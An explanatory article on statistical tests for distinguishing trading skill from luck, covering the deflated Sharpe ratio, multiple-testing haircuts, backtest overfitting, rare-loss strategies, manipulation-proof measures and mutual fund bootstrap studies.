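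Pav's *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* compares ways to estimate the winner's true ratio. In its simulations, subtracting the expected maximum from the winner's ratio corrected too much when true ratios followed a normal distribution. The James–Stein estimator did best over a wide range of cases. It moves every measured ratio towards the average of all trials, by a fraction roughly equal to the share of the variance due to luck. In the example, that share is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. If the 100 trials average zero, the estimate for the winner is 60% of 2.5, or about 1.5. A strategy can therefore fail the DSR and still be a reasonable bet, provided the trials are independent and the researcher has reported all of them.

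### Counting trials that overlap

The formulas assume independent trials, but the trials in a parameter search are rarely independent. A rule that looks back 50 days and one that looks back 51 days will make nearly the same trades, so the second adds almost nothing to the search.

Pav uses a simple model in which every pair of strategies has the same correlation, ρ. Each strategy's luck then has a shared part and a part of its own. Only the second part helps one strategy beat the others, so the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 1,000 trials with a correlation of 0.8, the expected maximum drops from 3.26 to 1.46, the same as for eight independent trials. MinBTL for a ratio of 1 falls from 10.6 years to 2.1.

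Real searches have a less regular pattern, so analysts estimate the effective number of trials from the data. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many independent sources of variation account for most of the differences among the return series. In *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, who work for the backtesting platform Minerva, apply a related method to each trial's parameters instead of its returns. Analysts can also group similar strategies into clusters and count each cluster as one trial.

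The random-price search gives a rough idea of the difference this can make. With 8,800 independent trials, the best ratio over four years should have averaged about 1.9. Bailey and colleagues found 1.27, about what 100 independent trials would produce. (One search can't settle the number, because the maximum also varies by luck.)

Reducing N can correct for the same overlap twice, because the measured ratios of highly correlated trials are close together, which already makes s small. In the example with 1,000 trials and a correlation of 0.8, using N = 1,000 with the spread across all the trials gives the right expected maximum. Using N = 8 with the same spread would give less than half that value. An analyst who sets N to the number of clusters should therefore also measure the spread across clusters.

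### Harvey and Liu's adjustment

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, start from a habit among investors of cutting any backtested Sharpe ratio in half. They replace the fixed cut with one that depends on the evidence. If a single test gives a p-value of p, the chance that the best of N independent useless strategies does at least as well is

adjusted p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

They then find the Sharpe ratio that would give the adjusted p-value in a single test, and call the percentage drop from the original ratio the haircut. In their example, a strategy has a ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15. In a single test, a ratio of 0.32 would give that p-value, so the haircut is nearly 60%.

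Adjusting for the number of strategies tested reduces weak results much more than strong ones. Assuming 50 tests, Harvey and Liu cut the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that buys cheap stocks by 50%, from 0.43 to 0.21. They cut the ratio of a strategy that favours low-beta stocks by only 8%, from 0.78 to 0.72. Part of this gap arises because the low-beta strategy has a record of about 87 years, while the other has under 50.

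Harvey and Liu compare three standard corrections for correlated tests. Bonferroni's multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's does the same for the smallest p-value but uses smaller multipliers for the rest. Both limit the chance of even one false discovery. The method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY) instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. In an example with six p-values from 0.005 to 0.06, Bonferroni accepts one strategy at the 5% level, Holm two and BHY four. Harvey and Liu prefer BHY because an asset manager can tolerate some bad strategies, unlike a failed part on a space mission.

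Harvey and Liu's method can give a very different result from the DSR. For the blog post's strategy, their independent-test formula reduces the Sharpe ratio from 2.5 to about 2.1, still far above zero, but the strategy fails the DSR test. Most of the difference comes from the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials, which their formula doesn't use. With the spread that luck alone would produce, the strategy passes both tests. Their method also doesn't adjust for skewness and kurtosis, which they leave to future research.

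### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach tests the selection process. López de Prado and his coauthors cut the return histories of all N strategies into an even number of blocks, 16 for example. They use eight blocks to choose a strategy and the other eight to check that choice. There are 12,870 ways to divide the blocks. For each one, they find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the eight blocks used for choosing, then rank it against all the others in the remaining eight.

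The output is the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), the share of divisions in which the winner falls below the median in the second half. If the strategies differ only by luck, the PBO will be around 50%. A value near zero means the winner usually stays above the median.

The procedure doesn't assume that returns are normal, but it needs the full return series of every trial, whereas Harvey and Liu's corrections need only test statistics. It also compares strategies only with each other, not with zero. The PBO would be near 50% for a hundred equally skilled strategies, although any of them would be a good choice, and it could be near zero for a hundred losing strategies if one reliably lost less than the rest.

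### When nobody knows the number of trials

Bailey and colleagues consider the number of trials essential but say that researchers "almost never" report it. Someone selling a strategy has a reason to understate it, and even an honest researcher may forget ideas that failed early. It is also unclear whose trials count. Harvey and Liu note that academics had tested at least 316 factors to explain differences in stock returns, so a new researcher's first attempt may build on hundreds of earlier ones using much the same data. They accept that choosing the number of trials to count takes judgement.

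A rough count of trials is still useful because the expected maximum rises slowly, by only 19% from 1,000 trials to 10,000. An investor can also calculate how many trials it would take to explain a record by luck, and then need only judge whether the researcher is likely to have tried more than that. A ratio of 1 over ten years equals the expected maximum of about 700 independent trials, and the chance of finding such a record by luck exceeds 5% after about 65 trials.

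Recording trials as they happen is better, because N is then a count instead of a guess. Gencay keeps a ledger of every distinct strategy that an automated search evaluates. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials in its ledger when it evaluated its main strategies. Many of those trials were measured by something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the paper set s from the theoretical standard error. With only 139 days of returns, the benchmark Sharpe ratio for one strategy was 0.26 a day, or about 4.2 a year, and a strategy would need an annual ratio above 6 to pass at 95%. Such a short record cannot realistically support a search that large. *QuantCortex* (2026) lacked a complete history of trials and reported only results conditional on the strategies it studied.

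### When a strict test rejects real skill

A higher threshold also rejects more skilled traders, and the 2014 formula sets a higher threshold than its confidence level suggests. It requires the winner to beat the expected maximum by 1.645 standard errors of a single strategy's ratio, but the best of many independent ratios varies much less between searches than a single ratio does. With 100 independent trials and a spread due only to luck, the winner needs a t-statistic of about 4.2. A search among useless strategies reaches that level 0.15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A threshold of about 3.3 would give a 5% false alarm rate. Most of the excess strictness disappears when trials are highly correlated, because shared luck then moves them together. For 1,000 trials with a correlation of 0.8, the false alarm rate is about 3.5%.

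Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured what strictness costs. Each simulated search had 40 candidates, five of them with real skill, and 322 days of data. Zheng compared a researcher who always adopts the best backtest with one who first requires a DSR of 0.95 and three simpler checks:

| True yearly ratio of the skilled five | Always adopting the best: share without skill | With the checks: share of searches that adopt anything | With the checks: share without skill |
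|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.3 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 60% | 0% |

At a true ratio of 1.3, the checks removed all the false discoveries but accepted a strategy in fewer than 5% of searches. At 2.5, there were almost no false discoveries to remove, but the checks still rejected every strategy in 40% of searches. The DSR alone accounts for most of these rejections. With 40 trials, it requires a t-statistic of about 3.8. At least one of the five skilled strategies would reach that in about 4% of searches at a ratio of 1.3 and 60% at 2.5. A cutoff of about 3.0 would give a true 5% error rate and raise those figures to 26% and 95%.

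Zheng also tested whether the checks did more than reduce the number of adoptions. A third researcher decided at random whether to adopt the best backtest, at the same low rate as under the checks. At a ratio of 1.3, 20% of the strategies this researcher adopted had no skill, compared with none under the checks. So the checks do carry information about skill, although each figure comes from only about twenty searches because adoptions were so rare.

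The choice of benchmark can make the DSR reject every strategy. When Zheng applied it to total returns in a market where share prices moved far more than the strategies' results, it rejected every skilled strategy, even those with a true t-statistic of 4. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the checks found a skilled strategy in 98% of searches where the true t-statistic was 4. A researcher who overlooked this step could easily conclude that the strategies were bad.

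There is little evidence that these tests predict live results. Santoni and colleagues combine the DSR, PBO, MinTRL and two other checks into a single score. In simulated markets, the score separated real skill from luck very well, but so did the DSR alone. On unseen real market data, the rank correlation between the score and later results was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. They point out that few of those strategies seemed to have any skill, which would leave little for the score to predict.

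### Top funds and leaderboards

A fund manager who has run one strategy for ten years has made a single trial, but an investor who picks the best of 1,000 managers has made 1,000. Whether the candidates are backtests, funds or trading programs makes no difference to the arithmetic. If none of them has skill and their returns are independent, the yearly Sharpe ratio at the top of the list will average:

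| Number of entrants | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The leader of a three-month contest among 100 programs would need a ratio well above 5 before its rank was good evidence of skill. Correlation among the entrants lowers these figures, as it does for backtests. Subtracting the market's return before ranking the entrants also helps.

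The number of entrants should include those that have left. Large mutual fund groups typically close funds that do badly, and Bailey and colleagues compare the effect to hiding failed experiments, even when the motive is innocent. They also describe a deliberate version, in which a swindler emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the swindler repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, a record that a guesser would match once in 1,024 attempts, and none of them knows about the other 10,230 recipients. On a leaderboard, someone can do much the same by entering many versions of one program and mentioning only the winner.

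An investor who can't find out how many candidates there were can ignore the returns that led to a trader's selection and count only those earned afterward. This tests only one trader, so the ordinary MinTRL applies. At a measured Sharpe ratio of 1, the new record must cover 2.7 years, while the original record would have to cover 10.8 years if the trader was the best of 100.

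## Rare losses and traders that change

All the formulas assume that a record is a fair sample of the trader's future results. That assumption fails when the largest losses are so rare that the record contains none, or when the trader's skill or the market changes. More years of data help slowly with rare losses but may not help at all with change.

### A loss that hasn't happened yet

A strategy that gains 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 49.5% in the other has an average monthly return of zero (0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 49.5). If the losses come at random, the chance of going five years without a loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, and the chance of going ten years is still 30%. An investor who puts in $100 has $135 after five good years, and $68 if the next month brings the loss.

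Adding ordinary fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1% a month makes the record look more natural. Over five years without one of the rare losses, the measured Sharpe ratio will be about 0.5 a month, or 1.73 a year, with a t-statistic of 3.9. The 2012 MinTRL formula would give a minimum record length of only 13 months.

That formula includes skewness, but the correction does nothing here. The strategy's true skewness is −9.3, and nearly all of it comes from the large loss that occurs in one month out of a hundred. If the record doesn't include that month, the measured skewness is zero, give or take the usual sampling error of about 0.3 for 60 returns. A record that includes the loss still understates the skewness, because the measured skewness of 60 returns cannot fall below −7.6, however large the loss.

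A clean record does put a limit on how likely the loss is. If the monthly probability is p, the chance of n months without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the rule of three:

highest plausible monthly probability ≈ 3 ÷ n

After five clean years, the investor can say with 95% confidence that the probability of the loss is below about 5% a month. At 5%, this strategy would lose an average of 2% a month. To show that it makes money on average, the investor needs a limit below 1%, which takes 300 clean months, or 25 years. Daily reporting doesn't shorten this, since 1,260 clean days limit the daily probability to 3 ÷ 1,260, which is again about 5% a month. The investor must also guess the size of the loss, because a clean record contains no information about it.

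Estimating the probability of a rare loss takes a far longer record than putting an upper limit on it. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) considers an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. Estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data (0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²).

### Lo's option-selling fund

Lo also simulated a hedge fund, which he named Capital Decimation Partners, using actual market prices from 1992 to 1999. It only sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, the strike, so selling puts resembles selling insurance against a crash. The strikes were about 7% below the index, and the options ran for up to three months.

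| January 1992 to December 1999 | Option-selling fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

A ratio of 1.94 over eight years has a t-statistic of 5.5. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when Russia's default shook markets, but it gained 27.0% in October and finished the year up 87.3%. It would have looked to an investor as if the fund had already survived its crisis.

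A stress test, which recalculates a portfolio's value after an imagined shock, makes the fund look much riskier. Lo's position data show that the fund began with $10 million and sold 2,300 option contracts at a strike of 360, when the index stood at 387. If the index had fallen 20% before those options expired, the fund would have lost about $10.5 million, more than it had. The S&P 500 fell that far on a single day in October 1987, about four years before the simulated record begins.

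Selling such insurance can be a legitimate business. Lo compares it to catastrophe reinsurance, where the sellers know the risks and hold matching reserves. Option buyers may also pay more than the protection is worth, which would give the fund a positive expected return. But eight years without a crash cannot show how much of the premiums the fund will eventually have to pay back.

Position data would have exposed this fund, but Lo describes a second one that is much harder to detect. It owns shares and borrows money but holds no options. When the price of one of its 500 stocks fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. It was following a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold puts, though the purchase looks like ordinary bargain hunting. A stress test on the smaller holding would have shown little risk, because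 the risk comes from the shares the fund buys as prices fall. The test therefore has to include the trading rule as well as the current positions.

Regulators face a similar difficulty. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, examined the form on which hedge funds report their risks to the government. Funds that hold options and don't report an estimate of their possible losses can give the same answers even when their actual levels of risk are very different.

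Returns alone sometimes give a partial warning of rare losses. Lo used hedge fund indexes from 1996 to 1999 to estimate separate betas for rising and falling markets. Funds holding emerging-market shares had a beta of 0.16 when the S&P 500 rose and 1.49 when it fell. This check works only if the record includes some market falls and severe falls resemble mild ones.

Spreading money over several such funds may not help either. In Lo's model, a shock that hits every fund at once has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each period, and its variance is ten times that of a fund's ordinary returns. The measured correlation between two funds is then about 0.01, but it rises to 0.91 in periods when the shock occurs.

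### Raising the ratio without skill

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, found that a manager who has no special information but can trade options gets the highest expected Sharpe ratio by selling them. Selling options gives up the rare very large gains, which add more to volatility than to the average return, and collects a steady premium in return for occasional severe losses.

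A manager can also raise the ratio without options, by taking more risk after poor results and less after good ones. Suppose an investor will test a two-year record of daily returns once, at the end. An unskilled trader who would pass after the first year moves the money into government bills, which leaves the t-statistic almost unchanged. One who wouldn't pass multiplies every position by five, so the second year largely determines the t-statistic. With independent normal returns, about 9.5% of unskilled traders pass this way instead of 5%. Fixing the test date in advance stops the investor from choosing a date when the record looks good, but the trader can still change how much each year counts.

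Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that such gaming has a large effect on popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. They also identified conditions that make a measure immune. A measure that meets these conditions is roughly an average of a power utility function over the returns. The analyst raises each month's growth factor to a chosen power before averaging, so large losses count for much more than gains of the same size.

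With a power of −2, for example, the rare-loss strategy (without the added fluctuations) scores the same as a certain loss of about 1% a month when the record contains the correct share of bad months. If the record has no bad months, the strategy scores the same as a certain gain of 0.5% a month. The measure removes the reward for rearranging risk, but it reflects only the losses in the record.

### Imitating a skilled manager

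Foster and Young proved in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010) that no pay system can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains how an unskilled manager can copy a skilled one's returns without knowing how the skilled one earns them.

Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to beat government bills by 10% this year. The manager picks an event with a probability of one in eleven, such as the stock market ending the year above some high level, and sells 110 million options that each pay $1 if it happens. At a fair price of about 9.1 cents each, the options bring in $10 million. The fund now has $110 million in bills, exactly enough to cover the payout. The options expire worthless ten times out of eleven, which leaves the fund 10% ahead. Otherwise, the fund pays the whole $110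 million to the option holders.

Repeating this every year reproduces any series of excess returns with a probability of at least 1 divided by their compounded growth. Foster and Young tabulate the chance that the imitation lasts:

| Faked excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
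| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

An excess return of 3% a year, which many investors would find more believable than 20%, has a better than even chance of lasting two decades. Reporting daily instead of yearly does not change these probabilities.

The manager meanwhile earns fees, commonly 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that an unskilled manager who fakes 10% a year on a $100 million fund, when Treasury bills pay 5%, can expect more than $40 million in fees over ten years.

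They then test four proposed reforms. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, known as the high-water mark. This doesn't deter managers who fake a record, because a faked record rises every year until the fund collapses. Making them invest their own money doesn't deter them either, because fairly priced options leave the expected value of that stake unchanged, and managers may be able to offset the risk elsewhere.

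Deferring the bonus until the end of the ten years is also a weak safeguard. The manager has a 39% chance of lasting that long and collecting $43 million. Foster and Young give that amount as the expected bonus, but their formula leaves out the 39% chance. Including it lowers the expected bonus to about $17 million. The manager can also expect about $24 million from yearly management fees, so the expected total is still around $40 million.

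Any penalty for poor results that is large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who beats bills by 10% a year could turn that $10 million into $25.9 million over ten years without any clients, again relative to bills, and so needs fees above $15.9 million to make the deposit worthwhile. At a fee of $15.9 million, an imitator has a 39% chance of gaining that amount and a 61% chance of losing $10 million, which is a fair bet, so any higher fee attracts both imitators and skilled managers.

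The theorem assumes that managers can sell options at fair prices and that investors see only returns. The argument about penalties also assumes that imitators care about expected earnings but not risk, although Foster and Young point out that a cautious imitator could spread the risk by running several funds under different names. They prove that imitation is possible but don't show how often it happens. They cite a 2004 finding by Agarwal and Naik that many equity hedge funds have returns like those of someone selling puts, but add that this doesn't prove intent. In the 2010 version, they conclude that deferred bonuses and clawbacks, which take back past bonuses after losses, need to be combined with information about a manager's positions and strategy.

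### A test that allows for hidden losses

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) gives an example of how badly an ordinary test can fail. Its hypothetical Piggyback Fund holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options, which have about a 2% chance of bankrupting the fund each time. The t-statistic for the fund's alpha is 17.

Their own test subtracts the risk-free rate and the market's contribution from each return, then compounds what is left. As with e-values, passing at the 5% level requires a twentyfold gain. The Piggyback Fund's p-value is 14%. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, has a p-value of 1.3% over the 34 years to 2010. After five years without a loss, the rare-loss strategy has grown by a factor of only 1.35, so its p-value is 74%.

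Foster and colleagues also use larger hypothetical positions to shorten the long wait for such a gain, subtracting the cost of options that protect against a total loss. Berkshire's p-value then falls to about 0.1%, but they add that correcting for selection raises it to 47.5% if Berkshire is the best of 500 stocks. Investors in a private hedge fund usually can't buy such options. Without that protection, the test is invalid if it multiplies the returns of a fund that might lose everything.

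This kind of test can also mislead when a fund's market exposure changes. Foster and colleagues describe a fund with twice the market's exposure from 1926 to mid-1968 and minus twice from then until 2010. Its beta over the whole period is about zero, so the adjustment removes nothing. By mid-1968, the fund has grown 226-fold without any skill. A test based on the highest value reached would give a p-value of 0.4%, so they use only the final value.

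### Skill that fades before the record is long enough

Real skill can disappear too. Competitors may copy a strategy, or the market conditions it relied on may end. Returns on published strategies have measurably declined. An automated trader may also change suddenly when its operator switches to a new AI model.

At a measured ratio of 0.5, MinTRL is 10.8 years. Suppose a strategy has a true ratio of 0.5 for five years and zero afterward. Its chance of passing a 5% test peaks at 30% at the end of the fifth year. After that, the zero-ratio years dilute the good ones, and by 10.8 years the chance has fallen to 19%.

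A strategy with a short-lived edge needs a high ratio to pass before the edge is gone:

| How long the edge lasts | True yearly ratio for 50% power | True yearly ratio for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.64 | 2.49 |
| 2 years | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| 10 years | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Even a strategy that passes may have no edge left by then, because these figures assume that the test lasts as long as the edge does.

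Gradual change sets a similar limit. Suppose the true yearly ratio drifts at random, typically by an amount q over a year. The best estimate of today's ratio gives recent returns more weight than old ones. However long the record, that estimate is never more precise than one from 1/q years of returns with a constant true ratio. If q is 0.25, a thirty-year record gives about the same precision as four years with a constant ratio, and the standard error stays near 0.5.

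### Testing for a change

A change-point test looks for a date on which a trader's performance shifted. For every possible date, the analyst takes the difference between the Sharpe ratios before and after it and divides that difference by its standard error. The standard error is √(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂) when the two parts of the record last Y₁ and Y₂ years. The date with the largest result is the estimated change point.

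Trying so many dates raises the chance of a false alarm, just as trying many strategies does. If the analyst looks for a decline anywhere in the middle 70% of the record, the 5% cutoff rises from 1.645 to about 2.7. Splitting the record also leaves less data on each side. Suppose a trader's true ratio falls from 1 to zero exactly halfway through the record. For an even chance of detecting the fall, the record must cover 10.8 years if the analyst knows the date and nearly thirty if not.

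Monitoring returns as they arrive is faster. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adapts the running total from the sequential probability ratio test. Each return raises the total if it fits a trader without skill better than one who still has the former ratio, and lowers it otherwise. The total never drops below zero, so years of good results can't build up a negative total that would delay an alarm.

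With the limit set to give one false alarm every twenty years on average, CUSUM takes about 3.4 years to detect that a trader with a ratio of 1 has lost all skill. For a ratio of 0.5 it takes about 6.6 years, longer than the five-year edge lasted. These figures assume that the evaluator knows the trader's original ratio exactly, which requires a long record.

### The Sharpe stability ratio

A 2026 proposal by Mario Bajo Traver and Alejandro Rodriguez Dominguez tries to measure how steady a trader's performance has been. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* explains the calculation. The analyst computes the Sharpe ratio over a rolling window, for example months 1 to 36, then 2 to 37, and so on to the end of the record:

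stability ratio = (average rolling ratio − benchmark) ÷ long-run standard deviation of the rolling ratios

Neighbouring windows share 35 of their 36 months, so their ratios are almost identical. The Newey–West method accounts for this overlap in the long-run standard deviation.

The measure adds information to the Sharpe ratio and the PSR. In one example, three simulated strategies all have a Sharpe ratio of 1.184 and the same PSR, but their stability ratios range from 0.290 to 0.401. A strategy that earned nearly all its profit in a single crisis scores lower than one that earned it evenly over time. *More on the Sharpe ratio* (2026), a short commentary for investors, suggests that steady earning of this kind may be the true sign of skill.

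Rare losses are a serious objection to that idea. The smoothest records often belong to people who are selling insurance or inventing their results. For 1990 to 2008, Portfolio Optimizer calculated a stability ratio of 1.55 for Fairfield Sentry, which fed money into Bernard Madoff's fraud, and 0.37 for the S&P 500. Portfolio Optimizer therefore treats a value of around 1.5 over twenty years as highly suspicious, and spotting such records may be the measure's most practical use.

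A trader's measured Sharpe ratio also varies when skill is constant. A three-year ratio has a standard error of 0.58, so a trader whose true ratio is always 1 will often show rolling three-year ratios anywhere from zero to 2. Ten years of returns contain only three separate 36-month windows, too few to tell this variation from a change in skill.

Users also need to check which scale a stability ratio is on. The documentation for Macrosynergy's software library treats the ratio as a t-statistic, so 1.96 corresponds to about 95% confidence. In Portfolio Optimizer's version, the analyst must first multiply the ratio by the square root of the number of windows. For the S&P 500, this multiplication raises it from 0.37 to about 5.0, while the ordinary t-statistic for the same 18 years is 2.8. Overlapping windows reuse the same returns and add no evidence, so the larger figure probably understates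 the uncertainty. Bajo Traver and Rodriguez Dominguez recommend resampling the returns instead of using this approximation.

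## What the records of human managers show

One manager's record is usually too short to show whether they have skill, but researchers can compare the records of thousands. As Cochrane explains in his teaching notes, luck alone would make the average returns of different funds vary by about the standard error of a single fund's average. Any wider spread must come from real differences between managers.

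### Mutual funds against simulated luck

That comparison is too simple for real funds, which take different risks, own many of the same shares and often have returns far from normal. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, therefore used a bootstrap, which simulates luck by resampling the returns that funds actually earned. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used another version on 3,156 actively managed US stock funds. Their data covered the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006, and their procedure had five steps:

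1. Estimate each fund's alpha and its t-statistic, allowing for exposure to the market, small companies and cheap stocks.
2. Subtract the measured alpha from every monthly return of that fund. The returns still fluctuate as before, but the fund's true alpha is now exactly zero.
3. Draw 273 months at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund.
4. Estimate all the t-statistics again from the drawn months and sort them.
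5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and average the results at each rank.

The simulated t-statistics show how funds would rank if they differed only by luck:

| Rank among funds | Luck alone | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
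| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, most funds did worse than simulated funds whose managers all had just enough skill to cover costs. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the sample, but about 92% of the simulations produced a higher t-statistic at that rank. Fama and French conclude that the true alpha of most of these funds was negative. Only the top 2% or 3% did as well as the simulated funds, and adding momentum to the benchmarks weakened that result.

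Before fees, more managers have very good or very bad records than luck alone would produce, so some managers add value and others destroy it. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. Standard deviations below 0.75% or above 1.75% fit the data poorly.

This is a small amount of skill compared with the noise. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, so skill accounts for only about 12% of the variance in measured alphas (1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 3.4²)). If a typical fund has a measured alpha of 5% before fees, the best estimate of its true alpha is therefore about 0.6%. After average fees of about 1.3% a year, its investors would have an alpha of about −0.7%.

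### Why the two bootstraps disagree

Kosowski and colleagues' study of funds from 1975 to 2002 was much more favourable to managers. It found that a sizable minority more than covered their costs and that these managers' alphas persisted. Among the 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, 29 had a measured alpha above 10% a year, compared with about nine expected from luck alone.

A major difference between the two methods is how they treat luck that funds share. Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately, while Fama and French drew the same months for all funds. If many managers own technology shares, a Fama and French simulation that draws several good months for technology makes all of them lucky together. Both methods may give the same average number of lucky funds, but the number varies much more between simulations when luck is shared, so a count of 29 is less surprising.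 Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on British funds and likewise found that the method of Kosowski and colleagues gives narrow confidence intervals.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) tested the separate and joint bootstraps on simulated funds whose skill they knew. The separate bootstrap found outperformance far too often when there was none, while the joint bootstrap missed funds with large true alphas.

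The joint bootstrap has trouble with funds that have short histories, and Fama and French required only eight months of returns. For a fund with 23 months of data, a random draw of calendar months might include 11 observations, or 42. The small draws sometimes produce enormous t-statistics, and the large draws don't offset them. The bootstrap therefore overstates how much luck can do, which makes real skill look ordinary. Harvey and Liu corrected this by requiring 60 months of returns or by discarding implausible t-statistics. The corrected evidence for outperformance lies between the two original results.

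### Estimating the share of skilled managers

A bootstrap can show that some managers have skill without showing how many. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated how many were skilled among 2,076 US stock funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006. It defined a fund as skilled if its true alpha after all costs was positive, and unskilled if that alpha was negative. A manager who picks stocks well but takes the whole gain in fees therefore has a zero-alpha fund.

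Their method estimates the share of zero-alpha funds from the number of funds with high p-values. If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas skilled and unskilled funds should mostly have p-values near 0. Suppose 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6. About 40% of zero-alpha funds should fall in that range, so zero-alpha funds must make up about 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75%, of the total.

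The researchers can then calculate how many zero-alpha funds will look good by luck. At a two-sided cutoff of 20%, a tenth of zero-alpha funds should have significantly positive alphas. Barras and colleagues found positive alphas at that cutoff in 8.2% of all funds, and luck accounted for all but 0.6 percentage points. Their final estimates were that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled, with a standard error of 0.8 points on the skilled share.

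The same calculation gives a false discovery rate from real records. At a two-sided cutoff of 5%, 2.2% of funds had significantly positive alphas over their whole lives, and luck explained 1.9 percentage points of that, so about 86% of the apparent winners had no skill by this definition. When Barras and colleagues split the histories into separate five-year records, luck explained only about half of the winners, and the estimated share of skilled funds rose to 2.4%.

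Shorter records revealed more skill, even though a test normally becomes more powerful as the record grows, probably because some managers had an advantage for a few years and then lost it. Successful funds attract money, which makes it harder to invest as large a share of the fund in their best ideas. Among the funds with the largest inflows, the estimated share with skill fell from 18% in the five years before the inflows to 2.4% in the five years after. The estimate from funds' whole histories also fell, from 14.4% in early 1990 to 0.6% in late 2006.

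*Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) argues that the false discovery rate method classifies far too many funds as zero-alpha. The method assumes that funds with real skill will have very small p-values, but a skilled fund with a short record often has an ordinary one. In simulations with realistic record lengths, the method misclassified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, and 90% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 1%. Studying more funds didn't reduce the error, because each fund's record was still short.

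They also point out an inconsistency in the original results. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses of about 1% a year, at least that many should have positive alpha before expenses, but the method found fewer than 10%.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, the original researchers, replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020) that other reasonable assumptions make the bias smaller. With data extended to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with a 2% alpha fell to 32%. This large improvement fits the theory that longer records give more power, but the method still misses about a third of funds with an economically important alpha. Both sides recommend checking how well the method suits the data before using it.

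The estimate of 0.6% is therefore probably too low, but this doesn't mean that many funds are worth buying. If true alphas before fees follow Fama and French's distribution and every fund charges 1.3%, about 15% of funds have a positive alpha after fees. The alphas of those funds average about 0.65% a year after fees, which is far too small for this method to detect.

### Whether winners keep winning

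Many investors use a simpler test and check whether last year's best funds do well again. In the latest US edition of a yearly study by the index company S&P Dow Jones Indices, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, followed funds that ranked in the top half of their category in 2021. If rankings were random, half would drop out each year and 6.25% would remain after four more years:

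| Category | Top-half funds in 2021 | Still in the top half every year to 2025 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US stock funds | 1,010 | 80 (7.9%) | 63 |
| Large companies | 334 | 15 (4.5%) | 21 |
| Medium-sized companies | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 8 |
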